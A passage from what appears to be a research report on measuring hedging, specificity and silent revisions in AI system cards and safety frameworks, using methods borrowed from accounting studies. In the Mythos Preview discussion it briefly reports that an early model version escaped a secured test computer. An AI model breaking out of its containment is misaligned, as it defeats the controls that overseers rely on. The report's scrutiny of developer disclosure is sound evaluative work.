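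OpenAI's 2025 hedge in *GPT-5* is almost the same sentence the company had used a few weeks earlier in *ChatGPT agent*, the card for a product that can operate a web browser and other software. The hedge may be accurate in both cards, since OpenAI may have had similar evidence about both, but readers can learn little from it about what OpenAI found when testing GPT-5 in particular. A year later, in *GPT-5.6 August update*, OpenAI again treated its models as High in biology and chemistry but left out the hedge's clause about definitive evidence. By then it may have had stronger evidence, or it may have stopped explaining a decision that had become routine.

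Anthropic's wording changed partly because its policy did. *Section 2*, a set of reading notes on the Claude Mythos Preview card, records that the version of the policy adopted in February 2026 put less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall judgements of risk. "Cannot rule out" would become rarer under such a policy even if Anthropic were just as unsure as before. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic also changed the CB-2 threshold from assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing to standing in for world-leading specialists, which it called a clarification. It is easier to say firmly that a model falls short of a more demanding standard, so the loss of a hedge between 2025 and 2026 doesn't show that Anthropic grew more confident in its models' safety.

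### Calibration or evasion

A writer is well calibrated if the confidence of each statement matches how often statements of that kind turn out to be true. So more hedging can be an improvement. If a developer's tests have become less conclusive, a card with as few hedges as the last one would overstate what the developer knows. Samadi, for example, regards the caveats in the o1 card as discipline because they limit the safety claim to what OpenAI measured.

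Hedges can also protect the writer. Zhou and colleagues cite interviews in which doctors said that they "tend to hedge more in medicine" and that a phrase such as "low suspicion" can offer legal protection. A doctor who changes "has" to "likely has" may be both correcting an overconfident draft and guarding against a lawsuit. Developers may also hedge for legal protection. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), which examines whether language models' rhetoric matches their grounds for it, observes that existing detection methods don't distinguish performed hesitancy from genuine hesitancy.

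Later events can help show whether hedges are informative. Suppose a developer makes 100 reassuring claims about a model, hedging 20 and stating 80 flatly, and 10 of the 100 turn out to be false. If 6 of the false claims were hedged, then 30 percent of the hedged claims were false compared with 5 percent of the flat ones, and the hedges were a useful warning to readers. If only 2 were hedged, both rates are 10 percent, and the hedges did not help readers tell which claims were less reliable.

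This test would work for claims that outsiders can check after release, such as "the model probably resists this attack", but not for "we cannot rule out that the model crosses the threshold", which hardly any later event could prove wrong. For statements like the second, a researcher has to ask whether the evidence justified the hedge when the developer wrote it.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that this model could not replace the rare expertise needed to design and use a novel weapon. The case rested mostly on sessions in which people sought expert-level ideas and sound strategic advice from the model, and the model fell short. The newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR knew of dated from the Opus 4.8 card in May. Some hedging is appropriate when conclusions depend so heavily on human judgement,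 and its absence from a card would be more worrying than its presence.

A larger study could do the same thing with numbers. For each claim in a card, coders would separately record the hedges and the strength of the evidence, using measures such as the number of attempts, the margin of error and whether anyone outside the company had repeated the test. Calibrated hedges should be more common where the evidence is weak. If hedges were just as common on a result from 3,000 attempts as on one from 30, they would look more like habit or legal caution. If they were more common on more embarrassing results, even when the evidence was equally strong, that would support the obfuscation hypothesis.

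A hedge is also harder to dismiss as self-protection when it changes a decision. Anthropic's doubt about Claude Opus 4 led it to apply stricter protections, which presumably cost it money and frustrated some customers. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a company might choose stricter protections for other reasons and cite uncertainty afterwards. Internal drafts and test records would settle more cases, but developers don't normally publish them.

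## Specificity: names, numbers and checkable statements

Specificity is how much a statement gives readers to check. It is distinct from hedging, and even a well-calibrated hedge can leave readers with nothing to check. A statement can be both hedged and specific, or neither, as these invented examples show.

| | Specific | Not specific |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | "We may have missed 3 of 40 cases." | "Our safeguards may have some gaps." |
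| Not hedged | "We missed 3 of 40 cases." | "Our safeguards are strong." |

Someone with access to the 40 cases could test either sentence in the first column, but nobody could test "Our safeguards are strong" because the developer hasn't explained what strong safeguards would stop. Neither "Our safeguards are strong" nor "We missed 3 of 40 cases" contains a hedge, so a study that only counted hedges would rate them equally.

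### Names and numbers as a share of words

*The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) uses a simple measure of specificity to study the section of US annual reports in which companies list their risks. The researchers used software that tags mentions of people, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, dates and times.

entity density = tagged names and quantities ÷ total words

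Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk sections, which suggests that investors learned more from them.

The seven categories suit annual reports better than system cards. In the phishing example from the start of this report, "It complied with 24 of 200 requests" would score nothing, because 24 and 200 are plain numbers. "It complied with 12 percent of requests" would score a point, even though it leaves out the number of requests. A version for system cards would also need to count plain numbers and the names of models and tests. With those additions, four of the phishing passages score as follows.

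| Passage | Words | Names and quantities | Entity density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 26 | 6 | 23% |
| Padded version | 54 | 6 | 11% |
| Flattering test substituted | 26 | 6 | 23% |
| Vague version | 26 | 0 | 0% |

The measure correctly gives the vague version a low score, but it also halves the score of the padded version, which contains the same facts. It can't detect that the developer has swapped the phishing result for a better one.

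*Operational Runbooks as Living Documents* (D'Antonio, Xie and Guo, 2026) measured both entity density and vague wording in runbooks, the instructions that engineers follow when a computer service fails. The researchers followed one organisation's collection for 17 weeks, as it grew from 57 documents to 78, and applied the same measures to several thousand pages of public documentation from GitHub, a site for sharing code. They measured vagueness by counting how often any of 30 markers, such as "may", "likely" and "usually", appeared per 1,000 words.

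They then ranked the documents on each measure and compared the rankings. A correlation of −1 would mean that a vaguer document always had fewer names and numbers, while 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated. The correlation was −0.38 for the runbooks and −0.26 for the GitHub pages. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which is only about 14 percent for the runbooks and 7 percent for the GitHub pages.

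Over the 17 weeks, vague markers in the runbooks became 9.7 percent more frequent, while entity density fell by only 3.5 percent.

The tagging software was trained on general English, not runbooks, and the list of vague markers includes "can", "should" and "about". Errors from these sources usually pull a correlation towards zero, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger than these correlations suggest. D'Antonio and colleagues didn't check either measure against human judgement, and they warn against reading the scores as grades. To show the risk, they gave a summary of their figures to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which called the rise in vague language "concerning", though they don't endorse that view.

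### Vague promises and missing instructions

Other measures cover only sentences that ought to be specific. In *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions, and Reputation Risk* (2024), Bingler, Kraus and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether a paragraph in a company's annual report makes a climate commitment and whether the paragraph is specific.

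cheap talk index = non-specific commitment paragraphs ÷ all commitment paragraphs

A company that made 20 commitments, 15 of them vague, would score 0.75 on the index. Companies with higher scores tended to have faster-growing emissions, so the index seems to reflect conduct as well as writing style.

Vague promises about AI safeguards, like vague climate pledges, are hard to break. In the cyber section of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic makes about three statements about its plans. It is continuing to improve its protections against misuse. It is exploring other metrics to report for future models. In future general releases of models with strong cyber skills, it plans to block prohibited uses and, "in many or most cases", high-risk uses that can also be legitimate. The first two statements are vague. The third names categories of use but not the proportion of high-risk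 cases that will be blocked, so the section would score 0.67 or 1 on the index, depending on whether a coder judged that statement vague. The index would be more reliable for a safety framework, which contains many more commitments.

Keyword Loss of Specificity measures instructions. A sentence with a word such as "must", "should" or "need" can look like an instruction, but it may contain no usable advice.

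Keyword Loss of Specificity = keyword sentences that are not instructions ÷ all keyword sentences

A score of 0 means that every sentence with a keyword is an instruction, and 1 means that none is. Rostami and Karlsson calculated 0.669 for 15 information-security policies and considered this poor. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* applies the measure to 48 reports from eight online tools. Of the 220 keyword sentences in these reports, 168 were not instructions, which gives a score of 0.764. The average of the reports' individual scores is higher, at 0.840, because reports with few keyword sentences tended to score worse.

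One of the sentences counted as a loss was a tool's instruction to follow transparency obligations "under Article 50, point 2". It names an exact provision, so it would score well on entity density, but it doesn't explain how to comply. When the researchers also counted statements of legal duties as actionable, the score fell from 0.764 to 0.150. Most of the apparent loss thus depends on what counts as an instruction, and stating the duties may be enough if a tool is advertised only as identifying them.

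The study also shows that reports with less hedging do not always give more actionable advice. The two tools whose reports hedged least were not the two that scored best for instructions.

Keyword Loss of Specificity would need changes to work on system cards, which mostly describe tests. Anthropic writes of one Mythos Preview test that "the model must survey what is available". The sentence describes the task clearly, but the measure would count it as a loss because it doesn't instruct the reader. A better version might find sentences with words such as "tested" and "evaluated", then count those that give no number, method or named test.

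### Safety keywords in open-weight model cards

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) on Hugging Face. They looked for safety terms from a list of risks published by NIST, the US standards agency. They found at least one information-security term for 288 models, a term related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers for 256, and a term related to harmful bias for 183.

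The number of safety terms depended much more on who made the model than on how popular it was. Meta's and Google's cards contained many, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation. This is compatible with the finding by Wu and colleagues that popular models have longer cards, because a longer card needn't contain more safety terms. They also compared popular models with unpopular ones, whereas every model in the new sample was among the most popular on the site.

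Copying may explain part of the difference between developers. Qwen models make up almost a fifth of the sample, and a developer that reuses one template for dozens of models contributes nearly the same count dozens of times. A difference between two developers' counts may therefore mostly reflect their templates.

A keyword match also shows only that the term appears. Chae and colleagues criticise disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content" that don't describe the tests, the failures seen or the conditions under which safeguards break down. Such a disclaimer is boilerplate that would fit any model from any developer, but it could still match a safety keyword. Keyword counts therefore measure coverage more than specificity.

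### The critique of the Mythos Preview card

A reader who knows a field can list the terms that a specific account should contain. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Six days later, *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, criticized the model's system card for devoting only seven of its 244 pages to the subject. According to the post, those pages did not contain the word "fuzzer", a program that feeds random inputs to software to make it crash, or the abbreviations CVE, CWE and CVSS, the standard systems for identifying flaws, classifying them and rating their severity.

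The count of seven pages is right for the section titled "Cyber", which runs from page 47 to page 53. The total of 244 pages is also about right. The edition that Anthropic revised on 8 April has at least 245, including a change log that the first edition presumably lacked, so 244 is probably not a mix-up with the Opus 4.8 card. But seven pages is an undercount if it is meant to cover all the security material. Anthropic also describes elsewhere in the card how an early version of the model escaped from a secured test computer, and an appendix covers malicious uses of the company's coding tool.

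The four terms are indeed missing from the cyber section. But flyingpenguin is wrong to say that the section has no comparison baseline and that everything in it is "Anthropic evaluating Anthropic". Anthropic compares Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models and reports results from outside testers, though it doesn't name them.

The section is vaguest about the claim that drew the most attention. Anthropic writes that the model can find previously unknown flaws and "in many cases" turn them into working attacks, but it gives no count and refers readers to a blog post for details. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) appeared on the same day as the card and contains some of what the critic wanted.

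| What the critic looked for | The card's cyber section | The blog post by Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flaws found | None given | "Thousands" of high or critical severity |
| Severity ratings | None given | Human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports |
| Comparison with fuzzers | None; only earlier Claude models | Fuzzers had missed a 16-year-old flaw in a video library |
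| Timetable for disclosure | Only that Firefox 148 had fixed the flaws used in one test | No later than 135 days after reporting a flaw to those responsible |

The critic had read the blog post and objected that Anthropic put "thousands" there and in its announcement, but not in the card. The objection is reasonable, because someone who reads only the card can't judge the size of the claim. The blog post doesn't establish the number of serious flaws either. Carlini and colleagues estimate it by assuming that the agreement on 198 reports holds for the rest, but they say they send the highest-severity reports to human reviewers first, so those 198 may not be typical. Finding a flaw that fuzzers missed also doesn't show how the two methods compare, which would require running both on the same software.

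In the comments, one reader argued that "basically no evidence" was unfair, given the 198 reviews. Another cited the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models". The critic replied that he had never denied an improvement, and that the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The institute's results support Anthropic's claim of greater capability, but they can't fill gaps in Anthropic's own account of what the model found.

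By September, Anthropic had used one of the terms that the critic had found missing. Its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists OSS-Fuzz, a project that runs fuzzers on widely used open-source software, among its cyber evaluations. If this is the test that Carlini and colleagues describe, however, it uses the project's collection of software to compare one Claude model with another. A keyword search would record an improvement even if Anthropic still hadn't compared its model with a fuzzer.

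### Exact figures without their conditions

A benchmark table can have a very high entity density and still be of little use. Readers can't interpret exact scores, like 71.2 percent on one biology test and 64.8 percent on another, without the details listed in the STREAM checklist, such as the number of questions and how well experts did.

Naming a test's settings may not be enough to make the test repeatable. For its cyber tests, Anthropic lists the model's effort level and two settings that control randomness but gives all three values as "default", so outsiders who don't know the defaults can't repeat the tests from that description.

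The Mythos Preview card also shows how much a result can depend on one test condition. Anthropic asked the model to turn 50 groups of Firefox crashes, found by an earlier Claude model, into working attacks. The model made five attempts per group, 250 in all, on part of the browser with some of the usual defences removed. According to a flyingpenguin post, the card's charts show that 72.4 percent of attempts succeeded completely, but only 4.4 percent did when Anthropic removed the two easiest bugs to exploit. The post adds that a 29-page briefing from three security organisations repeated the higher figure without mentioning the lower one.

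The critic concluded that the model was hardly better than its predecessors. Anthropic concluded from the same test that Mythos Preview could exploit four distinct bugs, while Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably. Readers can debate this because Anthropic published the second test. But a program that extracted only the text would miss both percentages because they appear in charts, and the first chart's caption contains only the claim that the model "dramatically outperforms" two earlier ones.

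Cyrek (2026) is more critical of this scientific style. For her doctoral dissertation, *Coordinating Meaning with AI System Cards*, she closely read system cards published between 2023 and 2025 and identified recurring patterns of meaning, a method called thematic analysis. She concludes that developers use "empiricism as a shield", combining the conventions of scientific publishing with benchmark tests while seeking to build trust. She also finds that the cards share a vocabulary centred on catastrophic risks and omit broader harms to society, such as the erosion of critical thinking.

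If Cyrek is right, entity density is a particularly risky measure, because citations, test names and decimal places would all raise a card's score. But honest researchers use the same conventions to make their work checkable, and a thematic analysis can't establish how often developers use them to deflect scrutiny. In the Firefox case, the critic took his most damaging evidence from Anthropic's own follow-up test. A useful measure would therefore separate out the figures that come with enough detail to interpret them.

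### Details withheld for security

Some passages are vague in order to protect people. Carlini and colleagues explain that they left out many details about the flaws Mythos Preview had found because over 99 percent were still unpatched, and naming the affected programs would have helped attackers. Entity density would be low in such a passage, just as it would be if a developer had nothing to report.

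But outsiders can't check what a developer withholds, and security is also a convenient excuse for withholding it. flyingpenguin reports that the security startup AISLE tested eight smaller models on a flaw Anthropic had named, a 17-year-old one in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight detected it. Recognising a flaw when pointed to it is easier than finding it unaided, so the result doesn't show that the smaller models match Mythos Preview. Still, AISLE could run the test within days because Anthropic had named the flaw, and nobody could do the same for the thousands it had not named.

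Carlini and colleagues offer a partial solution. For some of the withheld flaws, they published a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a document. Even a small change to the document would produce a different hash, so when they release the document, anyone can confirm that they haven't altered it. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Until then, a hash proves only that they had some document when they published the hash, not that the flaw was real or serious.

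The approach could work for other material too dangerous to publish in full, such as the questions in a biological weapons test. It would help only if the developer eventually released the document or let a trusted outsider compare it with the hash. A study of specificity could record such commitments separately, along with their deadlines, and later check whether the developer kept them.

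## Change between versions: repeated, added and dropped text

A reader can count pages, hedges and names from a developer's newest system card alone, but needs the previous card to see which passages the developer copied and which tests it stopped reporting. The previous card also provides a list of expected topics for scoring the new card's coverage. The developer can hardly call these topics unreasonable, because it chose them.

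The comparison has to separate text the developer carried over, text it added, and topics it dropped without notice. If an old card has 100 paragraphs, its successor has 150, and 80 appear in both, the developer has added 70 paragraphs and dropped 20.

carried-over share = repeated paragraphs ÷ paragraphs in the new card = 80 ÷ 150 = 53%

dropped share = missing paragraphs ÷ paragraphs in the old card = 20 ÷ 100 = 20%

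The new card is 50 percent longer than the old one, although a fifth of the old text is gone. Software can find the 20 missing paragraphs in seconds, but a person has to read them to learn whether they contained a safety result or something minor, such as acknowledgements.

Reusing text is often the right choice. A developer that runs the same test in the same way should describe it in the same words, since new wording would leave readers wondering what had changed. Repetition is more concerning in conclusions, such as the hedge about biological risk that OpenAI used in two cards a few weeks apart, because a conclusion should depend on what the developer found in the new model.

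### Cosine similarity

Accounting researchers have compared successive company reports using cosine similarity, which treats each document as a list of word counts.

cosine similarity = sum of (old count × new count) over all words ÷ (√sum of squared old counts × √sum of squared new counts)

The score is 1 if both documents use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common. The table compares an invented sentence, "We will test every model", with four possible successors. No word occurs twice in any of these sentences, so the numerator is the number of shared words.

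| New sentence | Calculation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| We will test every model. | 5 ÷ (√5 × √5) | 1.00 |
| We will carefully test every model. | 5 ÷ (√5 × √6) | 0.91 |
| We may test every model. | 4 ÷ (√5 × √5) | 0.80 |
| We will publish our results. | 2 ÷ (√5 × √5) | 0.40 |

Replacing "will" with "may" turns a promise into an option, but the cosine similarity score only falls to 0.80. In a document of 1,000 different words, replacing one would only lower the score to 0.999. Cosine similarity also ignores word order, so "Model A is safer than Model B" compared with "Model B is safer than Model A" would score 1.

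The measure is therefore better for finding the sections that changed most than for judging what the changes mean. Anyone using it on system cards should first replace model names and test scores with placeholders, because those change with every release even if the developer rewrites nothing else.

### Changes in annual reports

Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, used a score based on cosine similarity to study how US companies change the section of their annual reports in which managers discuss results. They reasoned that if a company's business has changed a lot but this discussion has not, the discussion is probably uninformative.

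Companies that had gone through larger economic changes rewrote the section more. Share prices also moved more after reports with more rewriting, but analysts' forecasts did not. Over the decade that Brown and Tucker studied, the sections grew longer but changed less from year to year, and share prices reacted less to the changes. Brown and Tucker suggest that the section had become less useful to investors as companies added more boilerplate.

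Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, argue instead that changes in the text were still very informative, but that investors were missing them. They compared US companies' quarterly and annual reports from 1995 to 2014 with each company's report for the same period a year earlier, so that seasonal differences wouldn't count as changes. Each month they sorted companies into five groups by how similar their latest report was to the earlier one. They calculated the return from buying shares in the group with the fewest changes and betting against the group with the most.

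With companies weighted by size, this strategy earned between 0.34 and 0.58 percent a month more than standard financial models would predict. When Cohen and colleagues looked only at the risk section, the figure reached 1.88 percent a month, or over 22 percent a year, though they regard results for individual sections as suggestive. Software that scores the tone of text classed 86 percent of the changes as negative. The other 14 percent predicted higher returns.

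Share prices barely reacted when the companies published the reports, but moved over the following months as the news came out in other ways. In its report for 2009, for example, the medical company Baxter changed a warning about one of its pumps from possible "additional charges" to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price didn't move for two months. Then newspapers reported tighter rules for such pumps and a recall of Baxter's, and the price fell by more than 20 percent in about two weeks.

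Some evidence supports the explanation that investors weren't comparing the texts. The effect came mainly from the two thirds of reports with no explicit comparison to the previous year, such as "compared to last year". It was also weaker for companies whose investors more often downloaded both years' reports, but this difference was statistically significant for only two of Cohen and colleagues' four similarity measures.

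They also point out that financial tables nearly always print last year's figures next to this year's, while the text appears without last year's version. Similarly, AI developers often put the previous model's scores in a system card's results table, but a reader who wants to know whether a caveat has disappeared has to find the old card and search it.

Assuming that changes in system cards would also mostly be bad news is risky for two reasons. First, Cohen and colleagues suggest that companies add warnings partly because shareholders tend to sue over bad news that a company left out. AI developers may feel the opposite pressure, since Wan and colleagues suggested that publishing risk results could itself expose a company to lawsuits. Second, cosine similarity and a measure based on the "Track Changes" function in Microsoft Word had a correlation of only 0.19, so they would often give different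 answers about which reports had changed most.

### Silent changes to safety frameworks

Similarity scores can't distinguish a stronger promise from a weaker one, so *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares developers' safety frameworks one commitment at a time. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and anything the developers had published about their revisions, then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven of the developers.

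A commitment is any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, however weakly. Zhu looked for each commitment's counterpart in the next version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. Commitments with no earlier counterpart counted as additions. A change was material if it affected the commitment's scope, threshold or strength, who had to act, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a given test result. Rewording and renumbering didn't count as material.

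The strength of an obligation has four levels, which run from "must" to "may" and one step beyond.

| Level | Typical wording | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | "must", "will", "commit to", or a plain statement of practice | "We will pause training." |
| Second | "intend to", "aim to", "expect to" | "We aim to pause training." |
| Third | "may", "could", "consider" | "We may pause training." |
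| Weakest | "recommend", "encourage" | "We encourage developers to pause training." |

A commitment that moves down the scale has become weaker. In one of Zhu's examples, a promise that a developer's safety case (its argument that a system is safe enough) "will be updated through red-teaming" became one that it "may be updated if deemed necessary". But the scale alone would miss most material changes. Microsoft, for instance, promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve, using "will" in both versions.

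Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision, such as a change log or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed in this direction. The question had three possible answers.

| Answer | Change | What the developer's account contains |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Meta no longer rules out releasing a high-risk model if safeguards reduce the risk enough | The old rule and the new one |
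| Partially announced | Microsoft discusses improvements half as often | "Adjusting the update cadence", without the direction |
| Silent | OpenAI replaces a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause on outside testing | Nothing in a list of twelve changes |

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that readers could not identify from the account. The strict version counts partially announced changes as silent, and the lenient version doesn't.

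strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ material changes

Developers published some kind of account of the changes for eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which the developers announced 140, partially announced 134 and did not mention 118. The share of unannounced changes is 64 percent if partially announced changes count as unannounced (the strict rate) and 30 percent if they do not (the lenient rate). The other four revisions have no rate because they were all by xAI, which published no account of them.

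These rates also depend on how finely one divides the text. If a developer announces a change to a whole section, splitting that section into more commitments can increase the number of changes that the announcement doesn't identify. When Zhu counted sections instead of commitments, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

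#### Weaker commitments

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Zhu counted 173 new commitments separately. Including them lowers the share to about 48 percent, so the 75 percent figure applies only to existing commitments, not to all material changes in the frameworks.

On the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. This fits the obfuscation hypothesis, but on the lenient measure the figures are 33 and 30 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap on the strict measure comes almost entirely from partial announcements. Developers were about as likely to mention the general subject of a weakened commitment as of a strengthened one, but less likely to make the direction of the change clear. Google DeepMind, for example, removed the figure "2x"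 from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but described the revised thresholds as "sharpened".

The pattern held in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, though some had very few changes that strengthened the policy, and OpenAI's had only two. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide the changes. The people who write change logs may be keener to describe the new parts of a policy they worked on.

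#### Types of account

Zhu expected the rate to depend on whether a developer listed its changes or described them in prose. The strict rate was 61 percent for lists and 70 percent for prose, but with only eight revisions, chance could explain the difference. The rate tended to be lower when developers listed more items. Zhu contrasts OpenAI, which listed twelve items and had a rate of 57 percent, with Microsoft, which listed six and had a rate of 86 percent. But OpenAI also made twice as many material changes, so both companies listed one item for every 3.5 changes. Across the eight revisions, the number of items per change was almost unrelated to the rate.

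A redline is a copy of the document with every edit marked, so no change is silent. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions. In the one revision of these that Zhu traced, the redline showed all five material changes, while readers of the two written summaries could fully identify only three. But a redline doesn't separate important edits from trivial ones, and Anthropic didn't publish one for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, where 58 of 86 material changes were silent on the strict measure.

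California requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change a framework, and the EU's code of practice asks for a change log explaining how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that developers should also have to list each material change and its direction, because even a sincere justification can leave readers unable to find what changed.

#### Language models as coders

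Claude models did the first round of coding under Zhu's written rules, and Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 commitments individually. Three further runs of the model often differed from these results on whether a developer had partially announced a change. Zhu then reread 249 disputed cases, had new copies of the model recode them without seeing the earlier answers, and revised the codes. The lenient rate is much less reliable than the strict rate, because these later steps cut it from 53 to 30 percent but changed the strict rate only from 67 to 64 percent.

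As a check, two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and on their direction, with Krippendorff's alphas of at least 0.92. Agreement was weaker on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent, with an alpha of about 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

No human coded the commitments independently of Zhu, who also wrote the rules and formed the hypothesis. All the models came from Anthropic, whose framework accounts for 165 of the 392 changes. Excluding those changes would raise the strict rate only to 66 percent, so the overall figure doesn't depend on how the models treated their own developer. Zhu didn't compare the results with other regulated industries, so it is unclear whether 64 percent is unusually high.

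### Tracing a test from one system card to the next

Zhu excluded system cards because they describe a single point in time, and nobody appears to have calculated a silent revision rate for them. A framework's promises should still hold after a revision, so dropping one counts as a change. But a system card describes a new model, and the developer may never have promised to repeat the tests it ran on the old one.

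A study of system cards could trace tests instead of commitments. When a test is missing from a later card, a coder could choose between four categories. The developer may have retired the test, either because it has replaced it or because it no longer considers it relevant. The test may be saturated, meaning that models now score so highly that it can't distinguish between them. The developer may also have moved the results to another report, or dropped the test without explanation.

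1. Choose the predecessor by a fixed rule, such as the last full card for the same line of models. An addendum usually covers only what has changed, so its silence about a test means little.
2. Search the new card for each old test by what it measures, because developers rename tests. If the test is there, record any details that have disappeared from its description.
3. If it isn't there, search the documents that accompany the card, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports or Google's framework reports. If the results are in one of them, code the test as moved and note whether the card directs readers to it.
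4. If the results aren't there either, look for a reason. Code the test as retired or saturated only if the developer gives that reason.
5. Code any remaining test as dropped.

In an invented example, the card for Model A includes 20 tests, and the card for its successor, Model B, includes only 15 of them.

| Missing test | Model A's result | What the coder finds | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry quiz | 97% correct | A note that models now score too highly for the quiz to be useful | Saturated, announced |
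| Laboratory protocols | 54% correct | A harder test, with a note that it replaces the old one | Retired, announced |
| Virology questions | 61% correct | Results in a risk report that the card doesn't mention | Moved, silent |
| Coding quiz | 98% correct | Nothing | Dropped, silent |
| Phishing requests | Complied with 10 of 200 | Nothing | Dropped, silent |

Three of the five absences (60 percent) are silent. A more lenient coder might not count the virology results as silent, because a determined reader could find them, and that would lower the rate to 40 percent.

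The coding quiz is probably saturated too, but the coder shouldn't supply a reason the developer didn't give. A separate column could record whether the last score was close to the maximum, which would also help check the reasons developers do give. If a developer called the laboratory test saturated when its last published score was 54 percent, readers would need to see the new score before believing the claim.

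Saturating a coding test is a selling point, but a model that saturates a test of weapons-related chemistry may be dangerous. Dropping the chemistry test without saying so would remove an alarming result from the system card, even if the developer had a good technical reason to stop using the test. Coders should therefore record whether a missing test's last result was unfavourable. If developers stayed silent about these tests more often than about other missing tests, that would support the obfuscation hypothesis, as the gap between weakenings and strengthenings does in Zhu's study. It wouldn't prove the hypothesis, because the developer may not have run the test on the new model.

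For tests that appear in both cards, the coder needs a list of details whose removal would count as material. The STREAM checklist could provide one for biology and chemistry tests. A similar list would suit other details, such as the ones on data contamination that a report from the research institute Simula found had been dropped. The scale from "must" to "may" would be useful mainly for a card's plans, such as Anthropic's statements about blocking cyber misuse.

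Coders would probably disagree most about partial announcements, as they did in Zhu's study. Readers of a sentence such as "We have updated our biology tests" would expect changes but wouldn't know that the virology questions were gone. Developers could remove most of this doubt with a short list of the tests that were in the last card but aren't in the new one, with a reason for each.

Comparing versions of a card is especially difficult when the card is a web page, because parts of the page outside the card can also change. ConductAtlas' *Version history* (2026), a log of changes to the page for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card, lists eleven changes between 6 July and 20 August. Ten mainly concerned links to other OpenAI articles, and the eleventh was to the formatting of the title. A program that compared whole pages would have counted all eleven as revisions, although the safety content stayed the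 same. Researchers should therefore remove menus and lists of links before comparing pages.

Researchers who compare versions can't ignore small edits. Zhu found nine framework files that developers had replaced without changing the version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as corrected spelling and repaired characters. But Meta had deleted the words "match or" from the sentence that defines which models its framework covers, which apparently excluded any model that equals the most capable existing ones without exceeding them.

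## Obfuscation: tests from accounting and whether they carry over

A deleted phrase looks the same whether the developer wanted to escape a rule or tidy up a sentence. The obfuscation hypothesis is about motive, so testing it takes more than finding text that is long, vague or hard to follow. The full inference has five steps:

1. The developer has an unfavourable result.
2. It gains if readers miss that result.
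3. It controls the wording.
4. The wording is harder than the content requires.
5. Therefore the difficulty serves to hide the result.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because the first four statements would also be true if a tired employee wrote a confusing paragraph about a bad result the night before a release. The argument is that hiding is the most likely explanation, so its strength depends on how many other explanations a study can rule out. Accounting researchers have worked on this problem for about twenty years, mostly by trying to establish how hard to read a company's report needed to be.

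### Li's study of annual reports

The best-known study, *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence* (Li, 2008), found that US companies with lower earnings wrote longer annual reports, which also scored worse on the Fog index, Robert Gunning's readability formula.

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of complex words)

A complex word has three or more syllables. The score estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs to understand the text on first reading. A text that scores 18 or more counts as unreadable. The table applies the formula to four versions of the invented phishing result from the start of this report.

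| Passage | Words per sentence | Complex words | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 8.7 | 3.8% | 5.0 |
| Padded version | 18.0 | 1.9% | 7.9 |
| Hedged version | 8.7 | 3.8% | 5.0 |
| Vague version | 8.7 | 11.5% | 8.1 |

Fog detects the padding but not the misplaced hedges. The vague version scores worse only because "minority" and "earlier" are long words. If the developer had written "a few" instead of "a minority", the passage would have been just as vague but scored better.

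In a 2006 draft of the study, Li analysed 55,719 annual reports filed between 1994 and 2004. Their average Fog score was 19.4, compared with 15.2 for a month of Wall Street Journal editorials. After allowing for company size, age, mergers and other influences, Li found that reports from loss-making companies had about 20 percent more words than reports from profitable ones. The difference in Fog was much smaller. Moving from the bottom quarter of earnings to the top quarter lowered the score by about 0.05, while the middle half of all reports spanned 1.7 points.

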